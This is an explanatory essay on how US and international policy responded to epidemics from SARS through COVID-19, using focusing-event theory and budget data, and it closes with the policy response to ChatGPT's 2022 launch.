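The government's response was small. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)*, Congress gave the CDC $16 million for SARS, and President George W. Bush added the disease to the list for which federal officials can order quarantine, the first addition in 20 years. At another U.S. Senate hearing, a senator complained that planned funding for the CDC's dilapidated buildings had fallen by $152 million that year and called for public pressure on Congress. By then the alarm was fading. The Harvard School of Public Health (2003) found that the share of Americans who thought their family was likely to catch SARS fell from 25% in April to 17% in May. The next year Congress put billions of dollars into drugs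 and vaccines against anthrax, smallpox and other weapons rather than natural epidemics. Five years after SARS, the main results still in place in the United States were the quarantine order and some research on coronaviruses.

Canada did more, because SARS killed 44 people in Toronto. It founded the Public Health Agency of Canada and stockpiled masks and other protective equipment for emergencies. But by 2010, auditors found that officials were unsure what the stockpiles contained, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (Witek and Schwartz, 2022).

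### Why bird flu counted as a warning

H5N1 bird flu killed far fewer people than SARS did in its worst year, but it led to much more legislation. It first killed people in 1997, when six died in Hong Kong. From 2003 it spread through poultry in Asia, and later in Europe and Africa. By November 2007 it had infected more than 330 people and killed over half of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007). Nearly all had caught it from birds.

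H5N1 was already extremely deadly, and people had little immunity to it. Officials worried that it might gain the one trait it lacked, the ability to pass easily from person to person, because flu viruses mutate constantly. The recorded fatality rate was probably too high, since doctors tend to miss mild cases. But if the virus had gained that ability and kept even a twentieth of the recorded rate, each case would have been about as dangerous as a case of the 1918 flu.

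Two other events made this argument more persuasive. In October 2004, production failed at a plant that supplied half of the country's injectable flu vaccine, and the resulting shortage showed how fragile the vaccine supply was. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and the government's poor response raised doubts about its readiness for any disaster.

The administration's view changed quickly, as its requests for money show. In February 2005 it asked for $120 million for pandemic preparedness in the coming fiscal year, and in July for another $150 million. In November it asked for $7.1 billion over three years. The first-year share for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) alone was $3.2 billion, about twelve times the two earlier requests combined. Congress granted $3.8 billion in December and $2.3 billion in June 2006.

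Bush announced the request together with a National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza. Under the strategy, the government would watch for outbreaks abroad, stockpile vaccine and antiviral drugs, and help states and businesses plan. It would also pay manufacturers to expand until they could make enough vaccine for every American within six months of a pandemic starting. Manufacturers grew most flu vaccine in chicken eggs, which was slow and required a reliable supply of eggs. A budget breakdown by Trust for America's Health, a public health advocacy group, shows $1 billion of the $1.76 billion in vaccine money going to a faster method that grows vaccine in cells. Other governments were also worried, and in late 2005 they agreed to create a United Nations office to coordinate work on influenza, as Kamradt-Scott and McInnes describe.

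Congress also passed two laws. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, part of the December 2005 spending bill, lets the HHS secretary issue declarations that protect companies from lawsuits over vaccines and drugs for an emergency. A former HHS official recalled in The New Atlantis' *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* (2011) that political appointees issued declarations for flu vaccine in 2007 and 2008 only after overcoming "quiet but persistent bureaucratic opposition".

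The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 put the HHS secretary in charge of the federal response to health emergencies and created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). A company has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a vaccine for a disease that may never spread. BARDA can pay for the expensive later stages of development, and the government can agree to buy the product, so the company does not have to depend on a pandemic to recover its costs.

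The agency and the legal protections lasted, but the funding soon fell. HHS funding specifically for pandemic flu rose from $50 million in 2004 to $5.7 billion in 2006, then dropped to $100 million in 2007. Congress passed two bills that year that would have provided more, but Bush vetoed both over other matters, one of them a timetable for withdrawing from Iraq. No organized group opposed pandemic preparedness, but neither side thought it important enough to save its funding from these disputes.

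### Indicators and sudden events

In 2006 Birkland gave bird flu as an example of a danger outside his theory of focusing events, because officials could see a flu pandemic coming as the indicators accumulated. Specialists still had to persuade others that the indicators mattered.

DeLeo (2017), in *Information Matters…Sometimes*, compared bird flu, swine flu and Ebola to find out when rising case counts lead to new policy. A rapid rise gets an outbreak onto the agenda, but politicians then have to deal with the emergency, and nobody has time to develop a proposal or build a coalition for it. Politicians usually ignore a slow rise, as Congress mostly did with the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s. But if they notice it, policy entrepreneurs have years to prepare, and new laws are more likely. The bird flu outbreaks in Southeast Asia from 2004 to 2007 gave them that time.

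DeLeo and colleagues later added a second dimension, how long an event lasts. They grouped SARS with natural disasters because cases rose sharply and the outbreak was mostly over within months. Bird flu developed slowly and lasted a long time. It had a large effect on congressional attention for such a small outbreak. In a regression comparing these diseases with COVID-19, they linked about eight extra human cases of bird flu to roughly a third more entries in the record of congressional debate.

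DeLeo's account explains why there were plans to fund in 2005, but not why the administration's request grew twelvefold between July and November. Human cases had not risen in proportion, and Katrina, a textbook focusing event, had struck in between. Bird flu therefore looks like a mixed case. The slow outbreak gave specialists time to prepare proposals, and Katrina made the government anxious not to seem unprepared again. DeLeo's theory also rests on a handful of outbreaks, most of which led to little or no legislation.

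### Swine flu and Ebola

The next pandemic came from a different virus, a new H1N1 strain known as swine flu. Doctors in Mexico identified it in spring 2009, and within weeks it was spreading around the world. In late April, 46% of Americans told Harvard pollsters they were concerned that it would infect their family, well above the figure for SARS. President Obama first asked Congress for $1.5 billion. In June Congress provided about $7.7 billion, but he had to make a further request before he could use most of it.

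The bird flu money now proved useful. Manufacturers made vaccine with the reserve supply of eggs, and health departments handed out drugs and equipment from the national stockpile. But most of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked, and only about a quarter of Americans took it. The virus killed an estimated 284,500 people worldwide, but it was milder than officials had feared. Sharfstein and Lurie conclude that the problems it exposed led to no major change in policy. The government had distributed more than 85 million N95 masks, which filter out most airborne particles, and never replaced them.

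In 2014 an Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people. A man who had traveled from Liberia fell ill in Dallas and infected two nurses. They were the only people infected inside the United States, but the reaction was intense. That October, weeks before a midterm election, 5% of Americans told Gallup that Ebola was the country's most important problem, about the same share that had named guns in the month the Senate voted on background checks. Governors of both parties ordered quarantines, and in some places police watched people's homes.

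Obama asked for about $6.2 billion after the election, and Congress gave him $5.4 billion in December. About $1 billion went to the Global Health Security Agenda, an international program to help countries detect and stop outbreaks. The White House also created a directorate for global health security in its National Security Council and drafted a step-by-step playbook for the next pandemic.

Much of this was gone within five years. The Trump administration dissolved the directorate in 2018 and moved some of its staff to other teams. Funding for global health security fell by half in 2019. The CDC's staff in China shrank from about 47 people to 14, according to reporting that Witek and Schwartz cite.

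### The cycle of panic and neglect

Public health experts call this pattern the cycle of panic and neglect. After an outbreak, Congress provides a large sum for the disease in the news. The money runs out after a year or two, and by then few people outside the field are asking for more. Meanwhile, the annual grants that pay for permanent staff and training shrink. Figures from Trust for America's Health (2019), Homeland Security Today's *States’ Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts* and *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* show the decline in the two main programs:

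| Annual federal grants | Early high | 2016 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and local preparedness | $940 million (2002) | $651 million | $675 million | $675 million |
| Hospital preparedness | $515 million (2004) | $255 million | $265 million | $275.5 million |

According to *New Report Shows Uneven COVID-19 Response Was Years in the Making*, the state and local grants lost nearly half of their value after inflation, and the hospital grants lost more than 60%. Some decline was reasonable, because a state does not need to buy new laboratory equipment every year. But local health departments were also losing the people who would use the equipment. *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States* reports that they cut more than 55,000 jobs between 2008 and 2017, many because of the recession.

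Emergency money could not make up for these losses. Congress usually restricted it to a particular disease, and a health department cannot fund permanent jobs with money that ends next year. The money could also arrive late. In February 2016 Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that causes birth defects. Congress took until September to approve $1.1 billion, and in the meantime the administration spent money left over from Ebola. When Zika receded, the government withdrew funding for a vaccine.

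The theory of "atrophy of vigilance" is more pessimistic than Downs's about the agencies that outlast public attention. It predicts that precautions begin to slip within one or two years of a disaster and are badly eroded within a decade unless something else goes wrong. Canada's experience after SARS supports it. The Public Health Agency survived, but by 2019 more than half of its budget went to health promotion and general disease prevention. Late in 2018, managers told its early-warning unit, which scanned the world for signs of outbreaks, to focus on domestic issues. In 2019 the agency closed a warehouse and threw away 2 million expired N95 masks.

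### Warnings and exercises, 2017–2019

American officials had many warnings in these years. In January 2017, Obama's outgoing staff led their successors through a pandemic exercise. That year, the Department of Homeland Security stopped updating its models of how a pandemic would affect hospitals and transport, after an internal dispute about whether the models were worth the effort.

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion with other federal agencies, states and hospitals. In its scenario, travelers brought a new flu from China, and 586,000 Americans died. During the exercise, federal agencies argued about who was in charge, states and hospitals could not work out what equipment was available, and cities made their own decisions about closing schools. A draft report in October described the government as lacking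 the money, preparation and coordination for such a pandemic.

That same month, researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked countries by how well prepared they were for an epidemic. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100.

In Gallup's polls in late 2019, Americans most often named the government as the country's most important problem, and hardly anyone named infectious disease. Even specialists were paying less attention to it. A 2019 report on the state of public health in Canada did not contain the words "pandemic", "outbreak" or "virus".

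### Capacity or false confidence

The near misses did build some capacity, mainly in vaccines. Research that began after SARS helped scientists quickly find a target for COVID-19 vaccines, and the search for better flu vaccines sped up work on mRNA, the technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines. The purchasing powers in the 2006 act let the government back several vaccines at once. This work needed long-term investment but not trained staff in every county, which may be why it survived years of public indifference.

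Sharfstein and Lurie argue that the rest of the system depended on untested assumptions, above all that local health departments could use the plans and products. The index encouraged reliance on such assumptions. On February 26, 2020, Trump cited the American ranking at a press conference on the new coronavirus, although the index had concluded that no country was fully prepared.

False confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the Crimson Contagion exercise had shown officials fairly accurately what would go wrong. The people who ran it knew about the shortages and the confusion over who was in charge, but they had a few months to fix them, no new money, and no public demand for action.

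South Korea did better at staying prepared. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another disease caused by a coronavirus, infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government drew up a list of 48 reforms, designated special hospitals for infectious diseases, and changed the law so that officials could trace patients through their phones and credit cards. In 2017 the country's disease control agency began a project to detect coronaviruses, and it adapted the project when COVID-19 appeared. Toronto's SARS outbreak had killed slightly more people and had also led to a new agency and new stockpiles. The countries differ in many ways, but one obvious difference is that people in South Korea had less than five years to forget their outbreak, compared with almost seventeen in Canada.

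## Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans and took up most of their government's attention for two years. In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem, compared with 13% for guns after the Parkland shooting and 5% for Ebola in 2014. By the autumn of 2022, the figure for the coronavirus was in the low single digits. The pandemic decided votes and Congress spent trillions of dollars on it, but preventing the next one never became a political priority.

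### Whether COVID-19 was a focusing event

In 2021, DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, checked COVID-19 against Birkland's definition of a focusing event and found that it clearly met only the criterion of harm. It was rare but not sudden, because doctors in China identified the disease in December 2019 and the first known community spread in the United States came in late February 2020. It was not concentrated in any place or group, although it hit elderly, Black, Hispanic and Native American people hardest. Officials also knew about it before the public did. The CDC activated its emergency management system on January 7, while most Americans heard little about the virus until February or March.

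The last point is weaker than it looks. Anyone could have known about the outbreak, because *The New York Times* first reported it on January 6, the day before the CDC acted. The main difference was that specialists understood what the report might mean, while other people had no reason to. Suddenness also depends on the observer. Epidemiologists watched the pandemic approach for two months, but many Americans saw schools, offices and sports leagues all close within about a week in March 2020. Not all scholars accept the verdict. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 article on how the pandemic changed attention to later disasters, calls COVID-19 "a prime example of a massive global focusing event".

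DeLeo and his colleagues also measured attention to COVID-19, SARS, bird flu, swine flu and Ebola. They counted stories in *The New York Times* and entries in the *Congressional Record*, which records what members say on the floor, that mentioned these diseases. The data cover the 103 quarters from the beginning of 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts, to estimate how attention rose with the number of cases of each disease. They expressed cases in standard deviations, which for COVID-19 were about 1.73 million cases each.

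| Measure of attention | COVID-19 coefficient | Increase per standard deviation, as published | Increase under a standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Congressional Record* entries | 0.706 | almost 70% | 103% |
| *New York Times* stories | 3.394 | more than 300% | about 2,880% |

The published percentages come from reading the coefficients directly, with 0.706 becoming about 70%. But a standard negative binomial model predicts the logarithm of the expected count, so a coefficient has to be exponentiated to give the change in the count itself. One more standard deviation of cases multiplies the expected number of entries by e^0.706, or 2.03, a rise of 103%. The two methods nearly agree for small coefficients. The SARS coefficient of 0.160 gives 16% when read directly and 17% when exponentiated.

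The model almost certainly uses logarithms, judging by its intercepts, although the paper does not specify the model's form. The intercept is the prediction for a quarter in which every disease is at its average level. If the model predicted the count itself, the intercept would be close to the average number of entries, 40.3. The published intercept is 3.238, and e^3.238 is about 25, a believable number of entries for an ordinary quarter.

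The standard reading also has a problem. COVID-19 had no cases in 100 of the 103 quarters, so for the standard deviation to be as large as 1.73 million, at least one quarter of 2020 must have had more than 10 million cases, nearly six standard deviations above the average. For that quarter, a coefficient of 3.394 would predict billions of newspaper stories. The reported scale is therefore probably wrong in some way, and it is safer not to rely on any of the percentages. The search also used the term "COVID-19", so it would have missed early articles that said only "coronavirus". The pandemic's dominance of Congress and the news in 2020 is clear without a regression, and the study's description of what Congress did with that attention is more useful.

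### Relief before prevention

Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020. The first gave federal agencies $8.3 billion to fight the outbreak and went from introduction to signature in two days. The largest, the $2 trillion CARES Act, sent money to individuals, small businesses, hospitals and damaged industries. Others paid for sick leave and free tests, and extended death benefits to police officers and firefighters who caught the virus at work. DeLeo and colleagues compare these laws to the relief money that follows a hurricane. They found that none of the eleven tried to change institutions to prevent a similar crisis. The best example of learning they could find was Congress loosening the rules for small business loans after the businesses complained.

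Nobody could reasonably have asked Congress to redesign the public health system in April 2020, when hospitals were running out of masks. Members worked from home for three months, until June, and held only three series of votes in that time, all on COVID-19. Some of the emergency spending had lasting value, since it paid for vaccine research and new laboratory equipment. In March 2021, a further relief law provided $7.7 billion to hire public health workers. But this was one-time money, like the emergency funds after earlier outbreaks.

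After the oil stops flowing from a spill, legislators can ask how to prevent another while people are still angry. COVID-19 lasted so long that Congress was still dealing with the emergency when public attention peaked. DeLeo and his colleagues thought Congress would probably turn to prevention later and reform the public health system "once the pandemic recedes", perhaps on the scale of the changes after September 11, 2001.

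### The $65 billion plan

The Biden administration tried to start preparing for the next pandemic before COVID-19 was over. On his first day in office, Joe Biden ordered a review of the country's defenses against biological threats and restored the global health security directorate that Donald Trump had dissolved. The resulting plan, the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), came out that September. It set goals for vaccines and tests, early warning, public health departments, and stockpiles of protective equipment, and proposed a single "mission control" office to run the work. In an accompanying fact sheet, the White House (2021) compared the effort to the Apollo program and argued that prevention would cost far less than another pandemic.

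The Biden administration's pandemic preparedness plan would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Biden Administration Outlines $65.3-Bn Pandemic Preparedness Plan*. That is about 3% of the cost of the CARES Act, or roughly $20 a year per American if spread over ten years. ASCP's *Biden Administration Seeking $65B For Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) reported that the administration asked Congress for at least $15 billion immediately. This was half the $30 billion that Elizabeth Warren and other Democratic senators had called for in a July letter quoted by NY1 (2021).

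Democrats put the money in the Build Back Better Act, a huge bill on climate, child care and health that they could pass without Republican votes. A House committee approved $16 billion for preparedness, and city health departments and their allies asked congressional leaders to keep the full amount (Big Cities Health Coalition, *BCHC and Partners Urge Congress to Support $16 billion in Pandemic Preparedness*, 2021). But Democrats had to shrink the bill to hold their party together, and in December 2021 Joe Manchin, whose vote they needed in the Senate, said he would not support it. The smaller law that replaced it in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, dealt with climate, drug prices and taxes and had no money for pandemic preparedness. Biden had meanwhile asked for $88 billion over five years in his 2022 budget proposal, which Congress did not provide either.

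In September 2022 the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) reported that agencies had made progress on "a number of" the plan's goals with the money and powers they already had.

### The PREVENT Pandemics Act and the missing commission

Congress passed one substantial law on preparedness, the PREVENT Pandemics Act. Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, and Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, led the Senate's health committee and wrote the act, drawing on 41 bills and the ideas of 35 senators. Their committee approved it in March 2022, and it became law on December 29 as part of a $1.7 trillion spending bill, nearly three years after the first American case. The Senate vote was 68 to 29 and the House vote 225 to 201, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges, but members were voting on the whole spending bill, so the totals are weak evidence of support for the preparedness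 provisions.

*PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (Sekar, 2023), a guide for Congress, describes the act as the first set of broad reforms to preparedness policy since the pandemic began. The act created the White House office that the 2021 plan had proposed and required the Senate to confirm future CDC directors. It authorized programs for sharing health data, sequencing viral genes and forecasting epidemics. It also dealt with national and state stockpiles and with keeping factories ready to make medical products in an emergency.

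An authorization lets an agency run a program, but Congress must still appropriate the money every year. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022) criticized the lack of new spending, including on COVID-19 itself. The CDC's 2023 budget did rise by $760 million to $9.2 billion, but that increase of about 9% was not much more than inflation. Grants for state and local preparedness rose from $675 million in 2020 to about $735 million in 2023, but after inflation they were worth less than before the pandemic.

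Many of the government's preparedness powers came from the 2006 law passed during the bird flu scare, and Congress has to renew that law every few years. Sekar notes that the new act mostly kept the old expiration dates, which left the renewal to the next Congress. Several provisions expired in September 2023. Negotiators put a renewal into a spending deal in December 2024, but the deal collapsed when Trump, then president-elect, and Elon Musk opposed it. The shorter bill that passed did not include the renewal.

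The first section of Murray and Burr's *PREVENT Pandemics Act* (Senate HELP Committee) would have had a bipartisan task force, modeled on the 9/11 Commission, conduct a "comprehensive review" of the COVID-19 response. Ten days before the bill became law, Axios (2022) reported that negotiators had dropped this provision. Joe Lieberman, a former senator who had helped create the 9/11 Commission, co-chaired the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group. In a statement from the group, he welcomed the other reforms but said that such an inquiry could still teach the country a great deal.

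An inquiry might have been more useful after COVID-19 than after September 11, because an official account could have settled, for at least some people, which measures had worked. Without one, each party kept its own explanation of what had happened. A Republican-led House subcommittee spent two years investigating the pandemic and concluded in December 2024 that the virus had probably escaped from a laboratory. Democrats on the panel published a separate report.

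### States limit health powers

States acted faster, and often in the opposite direction. By the end of 2021, at least half the states had passed laws restricting what governors or health officials could do in an emergency. In March 2021, Ohio's Republican legislature overrode a veto by its Republican governor, Mike DeWine, to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Two months later, Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration would end after 21 days unless the legislature extended it. Other states barred officials from requiring masks or proof of vaccination.

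These laws are strong evidence that the pandemic did not leave people too tired for politics. Opponents of closures and mandates protested, ran for school boards, sued and won binding laws within about a year. Their grievances were immediate and easy to explain, because officials had closed their businesses or required their children to wear masks. Supporters of preparedness were asking for better data systems and larger stockpiles against a disease that did not yet exist.

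Some of the restrictions on governors' emergency powers were reasonable. Governors had used powers written for storms and floods to run much of daily life for more than a year, and a legislature can fairly ask to vote on such long use. But a limit that makes sense in the fifteenth month of a pandemic may be dangerous in the third week, when officials have to act before anyone knows how deadly the disease is.

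### The WHO agreement in late 2026

Governments also tried to cooperate better internationally. On May 20, 2025, the member countries of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted what WHO calls the world's first pandemic agreement. It would legally bind the countries that ratify it, but none has been able to ratify it because it cannot open for signature until members finish an annex on sharing pathogens.

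A country that detects a dangerous new virus would quickly send samples and genetic data to an international system. In return, participating companies would give WHO access to about 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. Poorer countries want this exchange because richer ones bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccine.

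The two sides disagree about how to enforce it. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Researchers like this because it is fast. But if nobody knows which companies have used a sequence, those companies can't be held to their obligations, and a country might share a virus and still wait a year for the vaccine.

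WHO members had planned to adopt the annex in May 2026, but on May 1 they agreed to extend the negotiations (WHO, 2026). In September they were still discussing which pathogens count as having "pandemic potential". In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for an advocacy group that supports the poorer countries' position, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported that delegates were calm and generally agreed there was no reason to rush. A ninth round ended on November 13 without a final text, though negotiators said they had made significant progress, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March, and the new target is May 2027.

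The United States will not be part of the agreement. Its withdrawal from WHO took effect on January 22, 2026, and it also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. Both facts appear in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. Other countries can go ahead without the United States, but it has many of the companies and laboratories that the annex is supposed to cover.

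American objections also held up a much weaker document, a non-binding declaration on pandemics that world leaders were due to approve at the United Nations on September 25, 2026. In the July draft, the United Nations (2026) described the world as "still insufficiently prepared". The United States and a few other countries prevented a consensus, so the General Assembly held a vote and adopted the declaration by 153 to 3, as allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* reports. The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it.

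### What improved

Pandemic preparedness has improved in some ways since 2019. Before the pandemic, no company had brought an mRNA vaccine to market. Manufacturers now know how to produce billions of doses. The method stays largely the same from one virus to the next, so they can begin designing a vaccine once they have the virus's genetic sequence. The PREVENT Pandemics Act lets regulators reuse some of what they learned from one product built on such a "platform technology" when they review the next.

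Surveillance also improved. In September 2020 the CDC began a national program to test sewage for the virus. Such testing can show an outbreak growing even when few people see a doctor. The agency later set up a center for forecasting epidemics. WHO opened a hub for epidemic intelligence in 2021, and it now aims to detect new threats within 24 hours. Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness* also lists new centers for sharing pathogens and for making vaccines outside rich countries.

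These gains are less secure than the vaccine research that followed SARS and bird flu. Few voters had heard of that research, so politicians had no reason to attack it. But by 2021 mRNA vaccines were a partisan issue. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, had BARDA wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The Trump administration also left the White House pandemic office with almost no staff, and its 2026 budget proposal would have ended federal preparedness grants to health departments and hospitals. Congress can reject such proposals, but no president had made one like it during the years of neglect before 2020.

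International funding has also fallen short of what experts recommended. In 2022 the World Bank and WHO estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare properly. The Pandemic Fund, which donors created that year to help close the gap, initially raised about $2 billion in total.

### Why prevention did not become a priority

Many people wanted to stop thinking about COVID-19. At the United Nations meeting in September 2026, the General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that "sometimes it is easier to pretend that it never happened". *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, reported that wars, natural disasters and artificial intelligence had replaced pandemics as the main subjects there, even though an Ebola outbreak was spreading through Congo faster than any before it.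 Exhaustion is a good explanation for the lack of interest by 2026, but a much weaker one for the defeat of the $65 billion plan. Congress was considering that money in the autumn of 2021, when the virus was killing more than a thousand Americans a day.

*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* argues that the pandemic made the public harder to engage on any issue, because so much information, misinformation and partisan conflict weakened both focusing events and the stories advocates tell about them. The researchers measured a year of Google search interest in each of 18 hurricanes, six before COVID-19, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower both during and after the pandemic.

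If they are right, any future disaster will have less effect on politics than the *Exxon Valdez* did. But the study compared only six hurricanes in each period, and hurricanes differ enormously in how many people they threaten. People also now look for news in different places, so fewer Google searches need not mean less interest. The study cannot show that COVID-19 caused the decline, and it did not measure interest in pandemics. Congress passed its first significant gun law in decades a month after the Uvalde shooting in 2022, which is some evidence against a general numbness.

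The cost of the disaster may also have crowded out prevention. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models how climate disasters affect policy. In the model, a disaster makes people more aware of the danger, and so more willing to pay to reduce it, but it also destroys output and forces the government to spend on rebuilding. If these costs are large enough, a disaster can slow prevention. Something similar may have happened in 2022, when inflation was high and many members of Congress thought they had already spent too much on the pandemic. But a government that had just provided $2 trillion through a single relief law could have provided $15 billion, so the constraint was at least partly what members wanted to spend money on.

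Polarization did more damage, though mostly to particular parts of the agenda. It explains the state laws, the attacks on mRNA vaccines and the American withdrawal from WHO. It explains much less about preparedness funding in 2021, when Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress and did not need Republican votes. Senators Murray, a Democrat, and Burr, a Republican, still wrote a law together on stockpiles and data.

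Disagreement about who was to blame, which also divides people after school shootings, made polarization worse. After COVID-19, people blamed China, Trump, governors, the unvaccinated and the CDC. Those who blamed the CDC saw no reason to give it more money. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, complained in *Omnibus Bill Throws More Money at CDC, Does Not Reform It* that the agency's bad advice had cost lives and closed schools, and that Congress was rewarding it with a larger budget. Suspicion of a laboratory leak also affected the PREVENT Pandemics Act, and much of the act's section on research concerns laboratory safety and foreign influence. Blame may also help explain why there was no commission, since the pandemic had spanned two presidencies and leaders of both parties had something to fear from an honest inquiry.

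Diffuse benefits probably best explain why the plan was not funded. Better preparedness would help everyone slightly, by reducing a danger that might not return for decades, and nobody can point to a pandemic it prevented. Health departments and professional associations lobbied for it, but they could not threaten to unseat a senator. Other programs in the Build Back Better Act, such as the monthly payments to parents, had millions of recipients who would notice their loss. When Democrats needed to shrink the bill, preparedness was one of the easiest things to cut, even though its $16 billion was less than 0.5% of the original $3.5 trillion.

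Research on other disasters supports this explanation. In a 2009 study of American elections, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A politician who wants to be re-elected therefore has good reason to wait for the disaster and then spend on relief, which is roughly what Congress did with COVID-19.

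## The release of ChatGPT and the policy response, 2022–2025

On November 30, 2022, the American company OpenAI opened a website where anyone could use ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. Millions of people tried it within days. Unlike COVID-19, ChatGPT did little visible harm, yet within a year the Senate had held hearings on artificial intelligence, 28 countries had signed a declaration about its dangers, and President Biden had issued an executive order on it.

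The launch of ChatGPT only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The public and most officials learned of it suddenly and at about the same time, and few of them had seen anything like it. But OpenAI chose the date, and the launch did not harm a particular place or group, though writers and illustrators might count as such a group. It revealed a capability, and people had to work out what harm might follow. Some worried about cheating in schools, others about jobs, elections or human survival. In this respect ChatGPT resembles Kingdon's CAT scanner, a symbol that reinforced a worry people already had.

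### AI policy before the launch

American legislators were already paying some attention to AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts 173 pieces of federal legislation in 2019 and 2020 that dealt with or mentioned AI. According to *How new issues become polarized*, states considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022.

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examines what was driving federal policy, using 63 documents that the government published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on its AI website. Schiff coded each paragraph of the roughly 2,300 pages for the problems, solutions and events it mentioned. He defined focusing events more broadly than Birkland does and sorted them into two groups. "Traditional" events included technical advances, military competition and computers beating people at games such as Go. "Transformative"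 events were scandals, disasters and protests.

Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a transformative one. Nearly 96% of the events they mentioned were traditional. By then, newspapers had reported wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars, but federal agencies hardly mentioned them. Fifty-seven of the documents discussed ethics in some way, but they seldom connected it to anything that had gone wrong. Only 13 documents treated public opinion as a factor.

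Schiff did all the coding himself, and executive agencies may be less inclined than legislators to bring up scandals. Still, his results suggest that officials were used to reacting to impressive demonstrations, usually by calling for more research and more skilled workers. ChatGPT was another such demonstration, and over the next three years officials treated it both as a warning and as a sign that the country had to move faster.

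### Who talked about ChatGPT

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* that a product launch can be a focusing event because it gives people something definite to debate. They collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in the nine weeks after the launch. They used a later OpenAI model to classify each tweet as positive, neutral or negative, and infer users' countries and occupations from their profiles. They then matched occupations to a government database of the skills each job requires.

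About 51% of the tweets were neutral, 31% were positive and 18% were negative. People whose jobs require more mathematics tweeted more positively, while those whose jobs require more writing tweeted less positively. The differences were small. One more unit of writing skill lowered the odds of a positive rather than a neutral tweet by about 10%. Programmers also joined the discussion earlier than writers and editors. On December 10, after a man described how he had made a children's book with ChatGPT and other AI tools, authors and artists responded with many angry tweets.

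The Twitter discussion became more critical over time. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that this happened because skeptics joined it, while early users mostly kept their opinions. Their regression shows that people who joined later were less positive, but it uses each person's average stance, so it cannot show by itself whether early users changed their minds. Twitter users are also unrepresentative of the public, and the study does not examine whether the discussion affected policy. The study is good evidence that the launch drew attention from people with very different interests, which is a weaker claim than Birkland makes about disasters.

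News articles on AI also became somewhat more likely to use language about danger. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share doing so rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it.

### The response of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading company stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the signers included the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google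 DeepMind and Anthropic.

The leading AI companies helped publicize the dangers of AI, whereas oil companies and utilities had tried to contain the accidents they caused. The AI companies were also the main source of advice on what to do about those dangers. On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Gulf News' *Why is US Congress racing to regulate AI* describes a dinner where he showed amused lawmakers how ChatGPT could write their speeches. It also quotes Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who thought there was "no one in the government who can get it right" and that the industry roughly could. If legislators believed that, they had reason to leave the subject to the companies, much as they leave dull and technical issues to specialists.

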